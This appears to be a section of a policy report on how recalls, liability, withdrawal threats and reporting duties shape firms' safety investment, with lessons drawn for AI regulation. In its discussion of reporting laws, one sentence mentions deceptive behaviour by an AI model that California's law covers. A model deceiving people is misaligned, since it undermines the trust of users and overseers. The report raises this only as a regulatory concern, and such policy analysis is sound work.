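Sales data show that distrust can also spread to competitors. Cawley and Rizzo (2005), in *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals*, used a national survey to follow patients before and after the withdrawal of seven drugs from six classes between 1997 and 2001. The results varied, but the remaining drugs showed some harm in more classes than they showed a benefit. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found that after a wave of toy recalls in 2007, many over lead paint, sales also fell for manufacturers that had recalled nothing. A manufacturer that recalled one type of toy did not lose disproportionate sales of its other types, so parents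 seem to have judged the type of toy more than the company.

In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) conclude from earlier research that rivals are more likely to suffer when customers know little about the safety of the rivals' products, or when the whole industry works in the same way. Repeated incidents may also matter. Higgins and colleagues found that when a group of similar drugs had only one label change during their study, other drugs in the group absorbed the lost sales. When a group had several label changes, its total sales fell by about 6%.

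### How rivals change the incentive to invest in safety

If a firm's incidents also cost its rivals money, part of the firm's safety spending protects them. The firm pays the whole cost but counts only its own share of the benefit, so it spends less than would be best even for the industry. In the earlier worked example, a firm that expected to lose $250 million from each incident spent $18 million on prevention. Suppose each incident also costs its rivals $250 million in total. An industry acting as one would have the firm spend $32 million, which would lower the probability of an incident from 8% to 4%. These firms have good reason to agree on common safety standards, though each would still prefer that the others pay.

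If rivals gain from a suspension instead, the firm stands to lose more, because customers who leave may not come back. If this raises its expected loss per incident from $250 million to $350 million, the firm would spend $25 million on prevention, even if the regulator did nothing differently.

Rivals that stand to gain also have a reason to find and publicise each other's faults. This could help a regulator by making attribution more likely and the lag shorter. Rivals do exploit bad news once it is public. Conti and colleagues found that when the FDA issued a warning about a leading drug, makers of competing drugs spent 49% more on promotion to doctors over the next three months. But rivals have reason to exaggerate, so a regulator would need to check their claims.

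A firm that finds a fault in a rival's product also has to consider whether its own product has the same fault. If it does, or if exposing the fault would bring stricter rules for everyone, the firm may be better off saying nothing. A regulator can therefore expect competitors to help more with faults specific to one product than with dangers shared by the whole industry.

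## Do firms invest more in safety after an incident?

In the earlier model of prevention, a firm bases its safety spending on what it expects to happen, so a past incident is not in itself a reason to spend more. Spending rises if the firm learns from the incident, for example that its product is more dangerous than it thought or that customers will now pay for safety. Spending can also fall, because an incident uses up money and staff. Most research compares firms before and after an incident, which doesn't show how much safety work they had already done for fear of one. Some of the best evidence that an incident can lead to safer technology comes from a case without a withdrawal.

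### CT scanners after the radiation overdoses

A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. In October 2009, the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had reconfigured a scanner a year earlier to give doctors a better view of blood flow. Newspapers then found other cases, including a two-year-old boy whose scan had lasted 68 minutes instead of a few. The New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years.

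The scanners had worked as designed. The FDA found about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, but concluded that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had not broken its rules. No firm recalled a scanner. But people came to think the scans were more dangerous. In a 2002 survey, only 9% of emergency doctors believed that CT scans raised a patient's lifetime risk of cancer. In a 2012 survey, almost all the doctors who responded knew that a head scan might cause cancer.

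Galasso and Luo used this change to test whether fear of a product pushes manufacturers towards safer technology. The US patent office sorts patents into narrow classes by subject. Of the 140 classes that cover radiation diagnosis, Galasso and Luo identified eight that deal with safety, such as shielding patients or controlling their exposure. They then compared patenting in 2005–2009 with patenting in 2010–2015:

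effect = change in the safety classes − change in the other 132 classes

The subtraction removes anything that affected all radiation technology equally, such as growth in the market. If the safety classes had followed the others, they would have had about 1.63 patents per class each year after the overdoses. They had 1.78 more, or about 110% above the expected number. With only eight safety classes, this amounts to about 14 extra patents a year.

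Safety patenting clearly increased, but the comparison may exaggerate the rise. If firms moved researchers from other radiation projects to safety, patenting in the other classes would have fallen, making the gap look larger. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the test with non-radiation devices as the comparison group. The rise was between 56% and 87% in most versions, and still 36% in the strictest, which left out every firm that patented in both groups.

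After 2010, manufacturers also submitted about 30% more applications to the FDA for new radiation devices than expected from the trend in other devices. Almost all of the increase came from applications that mentioned the radiation dose. The new products appeared before most of the patents, which suggests that manufacturers began with technology they already had.

Some of that technology was simple. Manufacturers added dose displays, alarms for settings above a limit, and software to record each patient's exposure. The FDA had suggested such improvements, and the industry's trade association wrote them into its standards.

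Other improvements required a different way of turning X-ray data into pictures. The usual method was fast, but a clearer picture required more radiation. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the picture and improves it step by step, and it can reduce the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice of an image, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even on modern computers it was slower, and by one estimate radiologists needed 90 days to get used to the images. After 2010, 38 of the 66 scanner applications that included iterative reconstruction mentioned a reduced dose, compared with none of the 118 without it.

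Firms not involved in the overdoses also responded. Siemens, whose scanners were not involved, introduced iterative reconstruction in 2010, the same year as GE, and Philips followed in 2011, the same year as Toshiba. In the published version of their study, Galasso and Luo report that large and small firms increased their patenting to a similar degree, but that large established firms introduced more new products and did more with the harder technology.

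There was no recall, so no manufacturer lost sales because of one or had to take engineers off other work to repair a faulty scanner. Galasso and Luo conclude that customers drove the change, and hospitals' behaviour supports this. Among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, high-radiation scans fell by about 20% relative to other scans. Yet hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners, relative to chest X-ray machines. Hospitals that had lost interest in CT would have done fewer scans and kept their old equipment. Industry insiders also said that doctors had asked mainly for better pictures, and that the radiation dose became a priority only after the overdoses.

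Pressure from the FDA probably helped spread the alarms and displays, but iterative reconstruction went well beyond what the agency had asked for. Fear of lawsuits is harder to rule out, since a hospital may buy a safer scanner partly to protect itself in court. Either way, manufacturers invested because they expected safer scanners to sell.

### Medical-device recalls

A firm that recalls a product has to repair it while trying to develop the next one. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) studied how this affected makers of medical devices in the United States from 2003 to 2015. It measured the time between a firm's applications to sell new devices and counted recalls for faults that could harm patients.

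Firms introduced new products more slowly after their own recalls and faster after their rivals' recalls. On average, a firm applied to sell a new device of the simpler kind about every 160 days. An increase of one standard deviation in its own recalls went with a 75-day delay in its next application, while an increase of one standard deviation in rivals' recalls went with an application 42 days earlier. The delay was concentrated in the type of device that the firm had recalled, where the same specialists would have to fix the old model and design the new one. The estimates for complex devices, such as novel implants, are erratic because they are based on only 191 applications, and one implies a delay of about four years.

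Guidant, a maker of heart devices, had an even longer gap. In 2005, after several patients died, it recalled some of its best-selling implantable defibrillators, which use electric shocks to correct dangerous heart rhythms. It did not submit another new defibrillator to the FDA for six years, while its main rivals, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted theirs in quick succession. The recall may not explain the whole gap, because Boston Scientific bought Guidant in 2006.

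In the 2019 paper, a single recall of the same type of device delayed a firm's next simple device by about 197 days. Stern's later presentation of the research, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, put the delay from a single recall at up to 43 days, which would still cost a firm more than $10 million in revenue. Rivals still sped up, by more than two weeks for a one-standard-deviation increase in other firms' recalls, but only if they had a broad range of products or were listed on the stock market. Smaller and more specialised firms may not have had the staff or money to do so.

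The researchers found no link between how long firms took to launch their next device after a recall and how good that device was. If the delays had come from more thorough testing, slower firms should have produced better devices, so the researchers concluded that recalls mostly distract firms. Firms may still have learned something, since a firm can improve a design without taking longer over it. Repairing the recalled device is also a safety investment, even if it holds up other work. Delay before launch is one of the few signs of safety effort that outsiders can measure, but it seems to be a poor guide to how much care device makers take after a recall.

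### Drugs with new safety warnings

Drug makers responded differently to bad safety news, by spending more on research. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) studied 607 listed drug developers from 2000 to 2016, 54 of which received at least one FDA public health advisory (now called a safety communication). The affected firms' earnings fell, but their yearly research spending rose, compared with other firms, by an amount equal to about 21% of their total assets. For comparison, the average developer in the study already spent 59% of its assets on research each year. The rise was equal to about 4% of the affected firms' market value.

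The firms responded by buying experimental drugs from other companies, not by starting more projects in their own laboratories. Their chance of buying one in a given year rose by about 8 percentage points, compared with an average of 6% across all firms in the study. They mostly bought drugs for the same group of diseases as the drug in the warning, and chose ones already in the middle or late stages of testing.

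Krieger and colleagues explain this with a model of a firm that has already built factories, a sales force and relationships with specialist doctors for one disease. Most of this is useless for other diseases, so when its drug fails, the firm wants another drug to sell in the same way. In an example with invented numbers, a newly approved drug for the disease was worth $1 billion before the warning and is worth $850 million now that customers are warier. A firm with no sales operation for the disease has to spend $200 million to build one. A late-stage drug has a 50% chance of approval, while an early-stage drug has a 10% chance and needs another $70 million of research.

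| | Affected firm | Rival with no drug on sale for the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an approved drug, less the cost of a sales operation | 850 | 650 |
| Most it would pay for a late-stage drug | 425 | 325 |
| Expected profit from continuing an early-stage project | 15 | −5 |

The affected firm can outbid the rival for the late-stage drug. If it pays just over 325, it expects to gain almost 100, compared with 15 from an early-stage project of its own. Before the warning, the rival would have expected a profit of 10 from its early-stage project, but now it expects a loss and stops the project.

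Real rivals behaved much like this. Firms that were developing drugs for the same group of diseases, but had none on sale, started fewer projects on those diseases and ran fewer late-stage trials. They did not cut their total research spending, so they seem to have moved money to other diseases.

Drug companies' payments to doctors also fit the explanation. Krieger and colleagues found that after an advisory, firms paid each doctor $846 a month less to promote the affected drug, but $290 more to promote their other drugs. The rise in research spending and acquisitions came mainly from firms with few late-stage drugs of their own to replace the affected one.

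A firm can spend more on research without spending more on safety. A firm that buys a replacement drug is trying to restore its sales, and patients are safer only if the new drug is less dangerous than the old one. Higher spending also may not produce more useful drugs. Higgins and colleagues attributed most of the loss after a label change to a decline in future innovation. Both findings could be right if investors expect a firm in trouble to spend more on research and get less from it.

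### Why drug and device makers respond differently

A device maker can often fix a faulty part or rewrite its software. A drug's danger usually comes from the molecule itself, so the firm can change the label or the dose but cannot repair the drug. If sales collapse, the firm needs a different drug, and it can often buy one that another company has already tested. This may explain why a recall takes up a device maker's own engineers' time, while drug makers respond to a safety warning by looking for an acquisition.

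Device recalls and drug warnings also affect rivals differently. A device recall tends to reveal a fault in one firm's model, and hospitals still need that type of device, so rivals can take over the firm's customers. Those customers are very attractive because gross profit margins in the device industry often exceed 80%. A drug warning can make doctors and patients doubt every treatment of the same kind, which makes that whole class of drugs less profitable.

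Part of the contrast comes from which rivals each study examined. Ball and colleagues counted firms that had recently been active in the same type of device and so could respond quickly. Krieger and colleagues mainly studied rivals that had nothing on sale for the disease. This difference cannot explain the whole contrast, because even the firms with competing drugs on sale earned no more after a warning.

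The findings for the affected firms are easier to reconcile. One study measures how soon a firm applies to sell a new product, and the other measures how much it spends on research, so a firm in trouble could spend more on research and still take longer to apply.

### What carmakers learned from recalls

Recalls of later cars are a better, though imperfect, measure of whether a firm's products become safer than new products or research budgets are. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examined all recalls from 1966 to 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States to find out whether firms learned more from voluntary recalls or from those a regulator ordered. An order might push a complacent firm to investigate thoroughly, or it might make the firm defensive, so that it does only what the order requires.

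Haunschild and Rhee found that carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from forced ones, measuring learning as a fall in later forced recalls. They attribute the difference partly to shallower learning after forced recalls. The effect varied between carmakers with a broad range of models and specialists.

This gives regulators a reason to try persuading a firm to act before ordering it to. However, firms that recall cars voluntarily may simply be better run. They may also have learned to act before the regulator does, which would reduce forced recalls without making the cars safer. And if carmakers make some "voluntary" recalls under pressure, as drug companies do, the two groups are less distinct than they seem.

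Frequent recalls may also leave a firm with too little time to learn from them. *Learning from failure* (Ni, Borisov and colleagues, 2023) compared carmakers' recalls with their recall-related patents from 1980 to 2019. These patents rose with the number of recalls up to a point and then fell. One explanation is that engineers learn from a few recalls what to work on, but a long series uses up the staff and money they need to do it.

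### Liability: more research or no supplier

The risk of a lawsuit differs between firms and between states even when nothing has gone wrong, so researchers can use lawsuits to study the effects of threats as well as incidents. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s and found that those that paid more for product liability insurance also did more research for their size, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). An insurance premium depends on the claims that the insurer expects, so it is a reasonable measure of the threat. But inventive firms may also make riskier products, so the threat of lawsuits may not have caused the research.

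In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo (2017) addressed part of this problem by using changes in state law. When states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, patenting of medical devices fell. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits presumably had less reason to pay for devices that prevented injuries.

Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. In 1990, after widespread problems with artificial jaw joints, the leading manufacturer, Vitek, filed for bankruptcy. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied Vitek's plastic and could afford to pay. Similar lawsuits followed against suppliers of silicone for breast implants. These suppliers sold to many industries and could manage without the implant business, so a growing number stopped selling to implant makers.

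That left makers of other implants, such as heart valves and pacemakers, short of materials even though their own products had not failed. Galasso and Luo excluded jaw and breast implants and found that patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage mattered more than any fear patients had of implants. DuPont and the other suppliers did not patent less in plastics.

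In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, but never rose high enough to make up for the earlier decline. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the value of any injuries that patients avoided.

They suggest that something similar could happen in artificial intelligence and robotics, where large companies supply general-purpose technology to start-ups. If a start-up cannot pay for the harm it causes, victims may seek compensation from its supplier, and a supplier that expects this may refuse to serve the riskiest uses. Society may be better off without some of those uses, but the supplier would decide based on its own legal risk, not the public benefit.

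Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves had less lasting effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of a given type while a large group of lawsuits over that type was under way. These groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Other firms that made the same type of device also slowed their applications, but by less. Applications for other types of device did not slow, and the firms' patenting did not fall. The slowdown ended soon after the lawsuits did.

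Firms therefore seem to have kept inventing but held back the results. A lawsuit takes up managers' time and money, and it gives firms a legal reason to wait, because the other side may use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a case.

The devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer. Users reported deaths and injuries less often than with earlier devices, and firms filed more safety-related patents. Firms introduced fewer new products and also took more care, unlike in the research on device recalls. A seven-year lawsuit gives a firm much more time and reason to change a design than a recall that delays its next product by a few weeks. But the lawsuits may also have kept older, more dangerous designs on sale longer, if firms were waiting for a verdict before replacing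 them.

### Responses to a threat are harder to measure

A study that compares safety spending before and after an incident can entirely miss the effect of the threat of withdrawal. Suppose two firms make the same product. One takes the threat seriously and already spends $18 million on prevention, as in the earlier worked example, while the other ignores it and spends nothing. When a third firm has an incident and the regulator withdraws its product, the careless firm raises its spending to $18 million and the careful firm changes nothing. The study would record an increase only at the careless firm and miss the spending that the threat had already caused at the careful one.

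To measure how the threat of withdrawal affects safety spending, researchers would need to compare similar firms that faced different chances of withdrawal, and know what each spent before any incident. The liability studies come closest, because insurance premiums and state laws vary even without an incident. But they concern lawsuits, and a firm with few assets and excellent prospects may fear a withdrawal much more than a lawsuit. Siemens and Philips also provide useful evidence, since they responded to the scanner overdoses without having had an incident of their own, but they were reacting to their customers rather than to the prospect of a withdrawal.

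Even the effect of a threat on recalls is uncertain. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) review research on recalls and describe several causes of recalls as under-researched. They also point out that a voluntary recall is a decision by managers to disclose bad news. A stronger threat could lead to more voluntary recalls if firms want to act before the regulator does, or fewer if they hope the fault will go unnoticed.

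### When an incident leads to safer products

Galasso and Luo built a model of the scanner case to explain when fear of a product encourages research and when it discourages it. Each possible product in the model has a level of quality, such as the sharpness of its pictures, and a level of risk. When customers become more afraid, some safer but lower-quality products become worth developing, and some higher-quality but riskier ones stop being worth developing. Total research rises if many safer designs are left to develop, and falls if existing products are already about as safe as science allows. Scanner makers had a lot of room to improve safety, partly because a method from the 1970s could remove most of the radiation. Without that room, the overdoses might have led to fewer scans and less research.

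Firms also need people to make the improvements. Unlike device makers after a recall, scanner makers had no recalled product to fix, so their engineers could concentrate on the next one. An industry executive suggested to Ball and colleagues that firms could set up separate recall teams so that development could continue. This would be easier for a large company than for one that relies on the same few specialists for both the old product and the new one.

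Another condition is that the firm under pressure can reduce the danger and would lose a lot by leaving the market. DuPont neither designed nor tested jaw implants and had plenty of other customers, so its simplest way to reduce its risk was to stop selling to implant makers. GE and Siemens designed their scanners and wanted to keep selling them. Pressure on a firm with little control over a product's safety is more likely to reduce supply than to make the product safer.

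Finally, customers have to care about the danger and be able to recognise a safer product. Hospitals could compare scanners' doses and advertise a low dose, which the head of radiology at one imaging centre called "a real selling point". Customers will not pay in the same way to avoid a danger that they cannot see or that falls mainly on other people, so the firm's reason to invest in preventing it has to come from a regulator or a court.

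## Does the threat make firms look for dangers or avoid finding them?

When a regulator withdraws only products shown to be dangerous, a firm can profit from not knowing whether its product is dangerous. A safety test may end the product's sales, and the firm gains little if the test finds nothing, because it could already sell the product. How strongly the threat of withdrawal discourages firms from looking for dangers depends largely on how the regulator treats a product before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

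### A model of the choice to investigate

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm developing a product that might cause harm. The firm has a fixed amount of money and staff, and it devotes a share *q* to investigating the harm and the rest to making the product work. With probability *q*, the investigation succeeds and everyone learns how large the harm is. But the more the firm devotes to investigating, the less likely it is to have a product to sell. The paper cites reports that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on long-term risks, never provided it, and later disbanded the team.

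The regulator can do nothing until the product is on the market. If the harm is known by then, the regulator either bans the product or allows it and fines the firm. If not, the regulator can investigate, with a chance of success that depends on its budget. If the investigation fails, the regulator has no proof and cannot impose a fine, but it may still try to ban the product as a precaution. Courts or politicians may block such a ban.

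Let *K* be the profit the firm expects from a successful product if the harm is known at launch, and *U* the profit it expects if the harm is unknown. The firm chooses *q* to maximise

chance of success × [q·K + (1 − q)·U]

It investigates nothing if

K − U ≤ f·U

where *f* is the rate at which the chance of success falls when the firm takes its first resources away from development. The left side is what knowledge is worth to the firm, and the right side is what the firm gives up to get it. If *K* is smaller than *U*, the firm would not investigate even if doing so cost nothing.

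Some invented numbers show how the regulator's rules affect this choice. A successful product earns $100 million. If its harm is mild (a 60% chance), the regulator allows it and fines the firm $20 million. If the harm is severe (a 40% chance), the regulator bans it. *K* is therefore 60% of $80 million, or $48 million. Each 1% of resources moved to investigation lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, so the firm investigates only if *K* is more than twice *U*. The regulator's own investigation succeeds 30% of the time, except in the fourth row.

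| What happens if the harm is still unknown | Profit if known at launch (K) | Profit if unknown at launch (U) | Share spent on investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays on sale | 48 | 84 | 0% |
| The regulator bans it | 48 | 14 | 29% |
| The regulator tries to ban it, but courts block half of such bans | 48 | 49 | 0% |
| The regulator bans it, but its own investigation succeeds 80% of the time | 48 | 38 | 0% |
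| The regulator bans it, and the fine for a mild harm takes the whole profit | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The second row is the only case in which the firm looks for danger. The firm looks only if it expects a ban to hold and thinks the regulator is unlikely to clear the product without the firm's help. It also has to keep some of the profit if it proves that the harm is mild.

### Why good regulation can remove the reason to look

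The regulator in this model cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profit. Figueroa and colleagues find that the firm investigates nothing under any rule that would still lead the regulator to make the best decisions for society as a whole.

If the expected harm is smaller than the product's total benefit to consumers and the firm, the best decision about an unproven product is to leave it on sale. Investigating can then only expose the firm to a fine or a ban.

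If the expected harm is larger than the total benefit, the best decision is to ban the product until someone shows that the harm is mild. The ban gives the firm a strong reason to investigate only if the firm can profit once the product is cleared. But the regulator also has to put enough effort into its own investigation, and it undervalues clearing a product because much of the benefit goes to the firm. The rules can correct this with fines that transfer the firm's entire profit to consumers, but the firm then earns nothing even if it proves that its product should be sold.

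Rules can make the firm look for dangers only by making some of the regulator's decisions worse. They can allow bans without proof while keeping fines moderate and, in some cases, limiting the regulator's budget. The firm then investigates to avoid a ban, but the regulator will sometimes ban a product that society would be better off having. This works only when the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers, because otherwise the regulator wouldn't use its power to ban a product without proof.

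Banning products without proof of harm sometimes does more harm than good, because some of the bans are mistaken. Figueroa and colleagues simulate a product worth 2 units to society, half of which goes to consumers. When the expected harm is 1.22 to 1.49 units, the firm should ideally spend 34% to 40% of its resources on investigating, but under the best available rules it spends nothing. Bans without proof become worthwhile once the expected harm reaches 1.65 units. At 2.46 units, the firm spends 46%, close to the ideal 50%, but the regulator's chance of discovering the harm is 45% instead of the ideal 64%.

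US drug law lets the FDA withdraw a drug that is "not shown to be safe", which comes close to a ban without proof of harm. But David Graham testified that the agency demanded strong proof of harm before it would withdraw a drug. If he was right, a drug company had little to fear from an unanswered question about a drug's safety.

The regulator should sometimes do some or most of the investigating. Figueroa and colleagues would leave most of it to the regulator in aerospace, where harm is relatively easy to assess and firms need their specialists for development, and to the firm for digital platforms, which regulators struggle to understand. AI models are probably hard for a regulator to assess too, but investigating them can take staff and computing power that a developer badly wants for its next model. That makes them more like gene editing, where investigation is a heavy burden on both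 sides and sharing the work is best in the paper's model.

### Products that firms can repair

The model is about products that a firm cannot easily change, such as asbestos or tobacco. AI developers can often change theirs, as Anthropic did when it trained a new filter for Fable 5 in under three weeks. In the example, if the firm could remove a severe danger before launch for $10 million, *K* would rise from $48 million to $84 million. The firm would still not investigate if unproven products stayed on sale, because launching without investigating would be worth at least as much. A cheap repair gives the firm a reason to investigate only if it expects an undiscovered danger to cost it money later.

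A danger discovered after launch often costs a firm more than one discovered before. Merck's investors, for example, expected Vioxx to cost the company far more than lost sales. The model leaves out this extra cost, so it is too pessimistic about whether firms will investigate. But the extra cost has to be very large to change a firm's decision. In the first row of the table, the firm would start to investigate only if every discovery after launch cost it over $200 million extra, which is twice what the product earns.

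The model understates the incentive to delay because it assumes that the firm sells nothing while the regulator investigates. Vioxx, however, stayed on sale for years while its effect on the heart was in dispute. The more a firm can earn during an investigation, the more it profits from leaving the question of safety unresolved.

The firm in the model also cannot hide what it finds. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that if it could, regulators would become more suspicious and more willing to ban products without proof. They leave open whether firms would then do more or less to look for dangers.

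### The effect of competition

Competition makes each firm search less for dangers. Figueroa and colleagues add a second firm and let the winner take the whole market, so a firm that moves staff from development to investigation may get nothing. The effect is stronger when luck plays less part in who wins. If the firm that spends slightly more on development nearly always wins, neither can risk investigating.

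In the paper's numerical example, a firm without competitors spends 47.5% of its resources on investigating. With two competing firms, both spend nothing when luck matters little. When luck matters more, each spends 18%, which gives a 33% chance that at least one discovers the harm. When luck matters most, each spends 31% and the chance rises to 52%, which is higher than the lone firm's chance.

That last result assumes that the two products share the same danger, so one firm's discovery applies to both. If the fault is specific to one product, only its maker's reduced effort matters. AI developers may also be closer to the case where luck matters little. If extra computing power reliably produces a better model, a developer that diverts some of that power to safety research can expect to fall behind.

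### How much firms test under different rules

Firms also run tests to gather favorable evidence. In Henry and colleagues' model of approval, withdrawal and liability, each test result changes everyone's estimate of how likely a product is to be good. The firm pays for tests before launch, abandons the product if the estimate falls too low, and launches it once the estimate is high enough. After launch, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost to the firm, and may lower the estimate enough to trigger withdrawal.

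A withdrawal rule alone makes the firm test a doubtful product, however expensive the tests are. If the firm launched right at the withdrawal threshold, it would have to withdraw the product immediately. It therefore gathers some favourable evidence before launch, so that some bad news afterwards would not force a withdrawal. As in the model of the choice to investigate, the firm looks for dangers because it could lose a product whose safety is in doubt.

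Henry and colleagues compare the withdrawal rule with a liability charge that makes the firm withdraw the product at the same point. Under the withdrawal rule, the firm pays nothing for harm done before withdrawal, so a launched product is worth more to it than under liability. It therefore tests an unpromising product for longer before giving up. If tests are cheap, it also launches on weaker evidence than it would under liability.

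Under approval regulation, the regulator sets the standards for both launch and withdrawal, and the firm decides only how long to keep testing before it gives up. The best combination of rules depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm.

| Benefit to others from a good product | Best rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Liability for the full harm | The firm faces the same gains and losses as society |
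| Small | Approval and withdrawal standards, plus some liability | Without liability, the firm would keep testing products that are probably bad |
| Large | Lenient approval and withdrawal standards, without liability | The firm receives too little of the benefit and would give up too soon |

Henry and colleagues place COVID-19 vaccines in the last row. A good vaccine helped many people besides its maker and buyers, and several governments promised manufacturers protection from lawsuits.

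Leniency is riskier if the firm can influence what anyone learns about its product's dangers. In this model, every test result is public, and evidence arrives after launch whether or not the firm wants it. In practice, a drug company that never starts a promised study can keep its product on the market because no unfavorable evidence appears. The case for lenient withdrawal standards is therefore weaker for dangers that only the firm can study.

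### Making a product harder to withdraw

A firm can make its product more expensive to withdraw instead of learning more or less about it. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, a regulator reverses an approval only if the future harm this would prevent exceeds the cost of reversal. A firm that expects a later review may therefore raise that cost on purpose. Their example is Facebook, which began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after buying the company, making a later break-up more expensive.

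They also describe a more welcome response. To avoid a reversal, a firm may behave better than it otherwise would, and they suggest that Facebook limited message forwarding on WhatsApp partly to win goodwill from policymakers. But some firms may drop a worthwhile product because they could lose their investment if the regulator reversed its decision.

An AI developer could make its model harder to suspend by persuading hospitals or banks to build it into their daily work. The developer would want those customers anyway, so outsiders could hardly tell whether it was also trying to protect itself from the regulator.

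### What happens to bad news in practice

A firm's decision not to look for dangers is hard to observe because it produces no test results and often leaves no record. Most of the evidence is about people who already had some sign of danger.

The FDA's voluntary reporting system probably misses most drug side effects, but this is weak evidence that drug companies avoid bad news, because the people who fail to report are often the doctors who see the patients. Doctors also have legal worries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits.

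The follow-up studies that drug companies had promised the FDA but not started by 2004 are better evidence, because the companies control them. Companies had a reason to put these studies off, since they tend to lead to earlier safety actions. But the studies also cost money, and companies faced no fine for failing to run them. The backlog could equally well reflect deliberate avoidance or a wish to save money.

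Firms may also keep fewer records of incidents in case the records are later used against them in court. Wei and Heim cite research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) on firms that do this. Other firms resist when a regulator asks for information. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects existed or gave misleading answers. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied.

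Firms can also delay a recall without acting in bad faith. In the United States, executives usually decide whether and when to recall a medical device, not the FDA, according to the University of Illinois. *The decision to recall* (Ball, Shah and Donohue, 2018) reports an experiment on what influences that decision, run with 167 managers at a large device company and repeated with 614 people recruited online. Participants were less likely to recall a device if a doctor could spot the defect before using it, and more likely to recall it if they understood what had caused the defect.

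The managers seem to have trusted doctors to catch faulty devices, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018). Many also wanted to know why a device had failed before taking an expensive step, although the FDA does not require firms to wait for an explanation. Managers who tended to reflect before deciding issued fewer recalls, perhaps because they looked for more information first.

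A threat of punishment for hiding dangers would do little to hurry a manager who sincerely wants to understand the problem. Waiting can also be reasonable, since a firm that does not know the cause may recall the wrong products. But not knowing the cause also gives the firm an excuse to delay a recall, and the less it spends on finding the cause, the longer it can use that excuse. This could be a serious problem for AI, because developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. The managers in the experiment all came from one company and were not risking their own careers, so real decisions may be even slower.

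### Duties to report

The most obvious remedy is to require firms to report what they know. One analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimated that mandatory reports from device makers make up 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. A duty to report can also change behaviour. In a study by Kesari (2023), consumers made about 10% fewer complaints of identity theft after states required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Companies may have protected their data better because they knew they would have to report a breach.

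The effect of the duty depends on its wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

New AI reporting laws have a similar problem of scope. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's duty to report applies mainly to harm that has already happened, while California's also covers some deceptive behaviour by a model before anyone is hurt. Some researchers want developers to report every incident and near miss. That would reveal more dangers early, but regulators might not have time to read all the reports.

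A duty to report applies only to what a firm knows, so it can make ignorance more attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product has a 10% chance of hiding a danger. If the danger exists and the firm hasn't tested for it, the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering it and withdrawing the product, which would cost the firm $100 million. The expected cost of not testing is therefore $3 million. A test that would reveal the danger costs $0.5 million. If the firm runs the test and plans to hide a bad result, its expected cost is $3.5 million. If it plans to report a bad result and lose the product, its expected cost is $10.5 million.

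A firm in this position would hide a danger if it found one. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, the regulator would have to add a penalty of more than $233 million for concealment. But that penalty would also discourage testing. Suppose the test is worth $2 million to the firm because it may show that the product works better than its rivals. Without the penalty, the firm would run the test, because the net cost of testing and hiding a bad result is $1.5 million. With the penalty, it would have to report a bad result, which would raise the cost of testing to $8.5 million, so it would not run the test.

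The firm would run the test and report the result if reporting cost less. If it could repair the product during a short suspension at a total cost of $20 million, testing and reporting would cost $2.5 million on average, even without the $2 million benefit, which is less than the cost of ignorance. Penalties for concealment are still useful against firms that learn of a danger by accident, such as the robotaxi company Cruise, which gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash in 2023. But they work best alongside milder treatment for firms that come forward.

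### Protection for those who report

US aviation has gone furthest in treating people leniently when they report problems. Since 1975, its Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million confidential reports of hazards and mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry, but it left NASA, which has no power over airlines, to run the system. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim report that the system has revealed hazards that no other source had picked up.

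Other industries have found this hard to copy. US railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete intensely and already share little about their models. Aviation's voluntary schemes also rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

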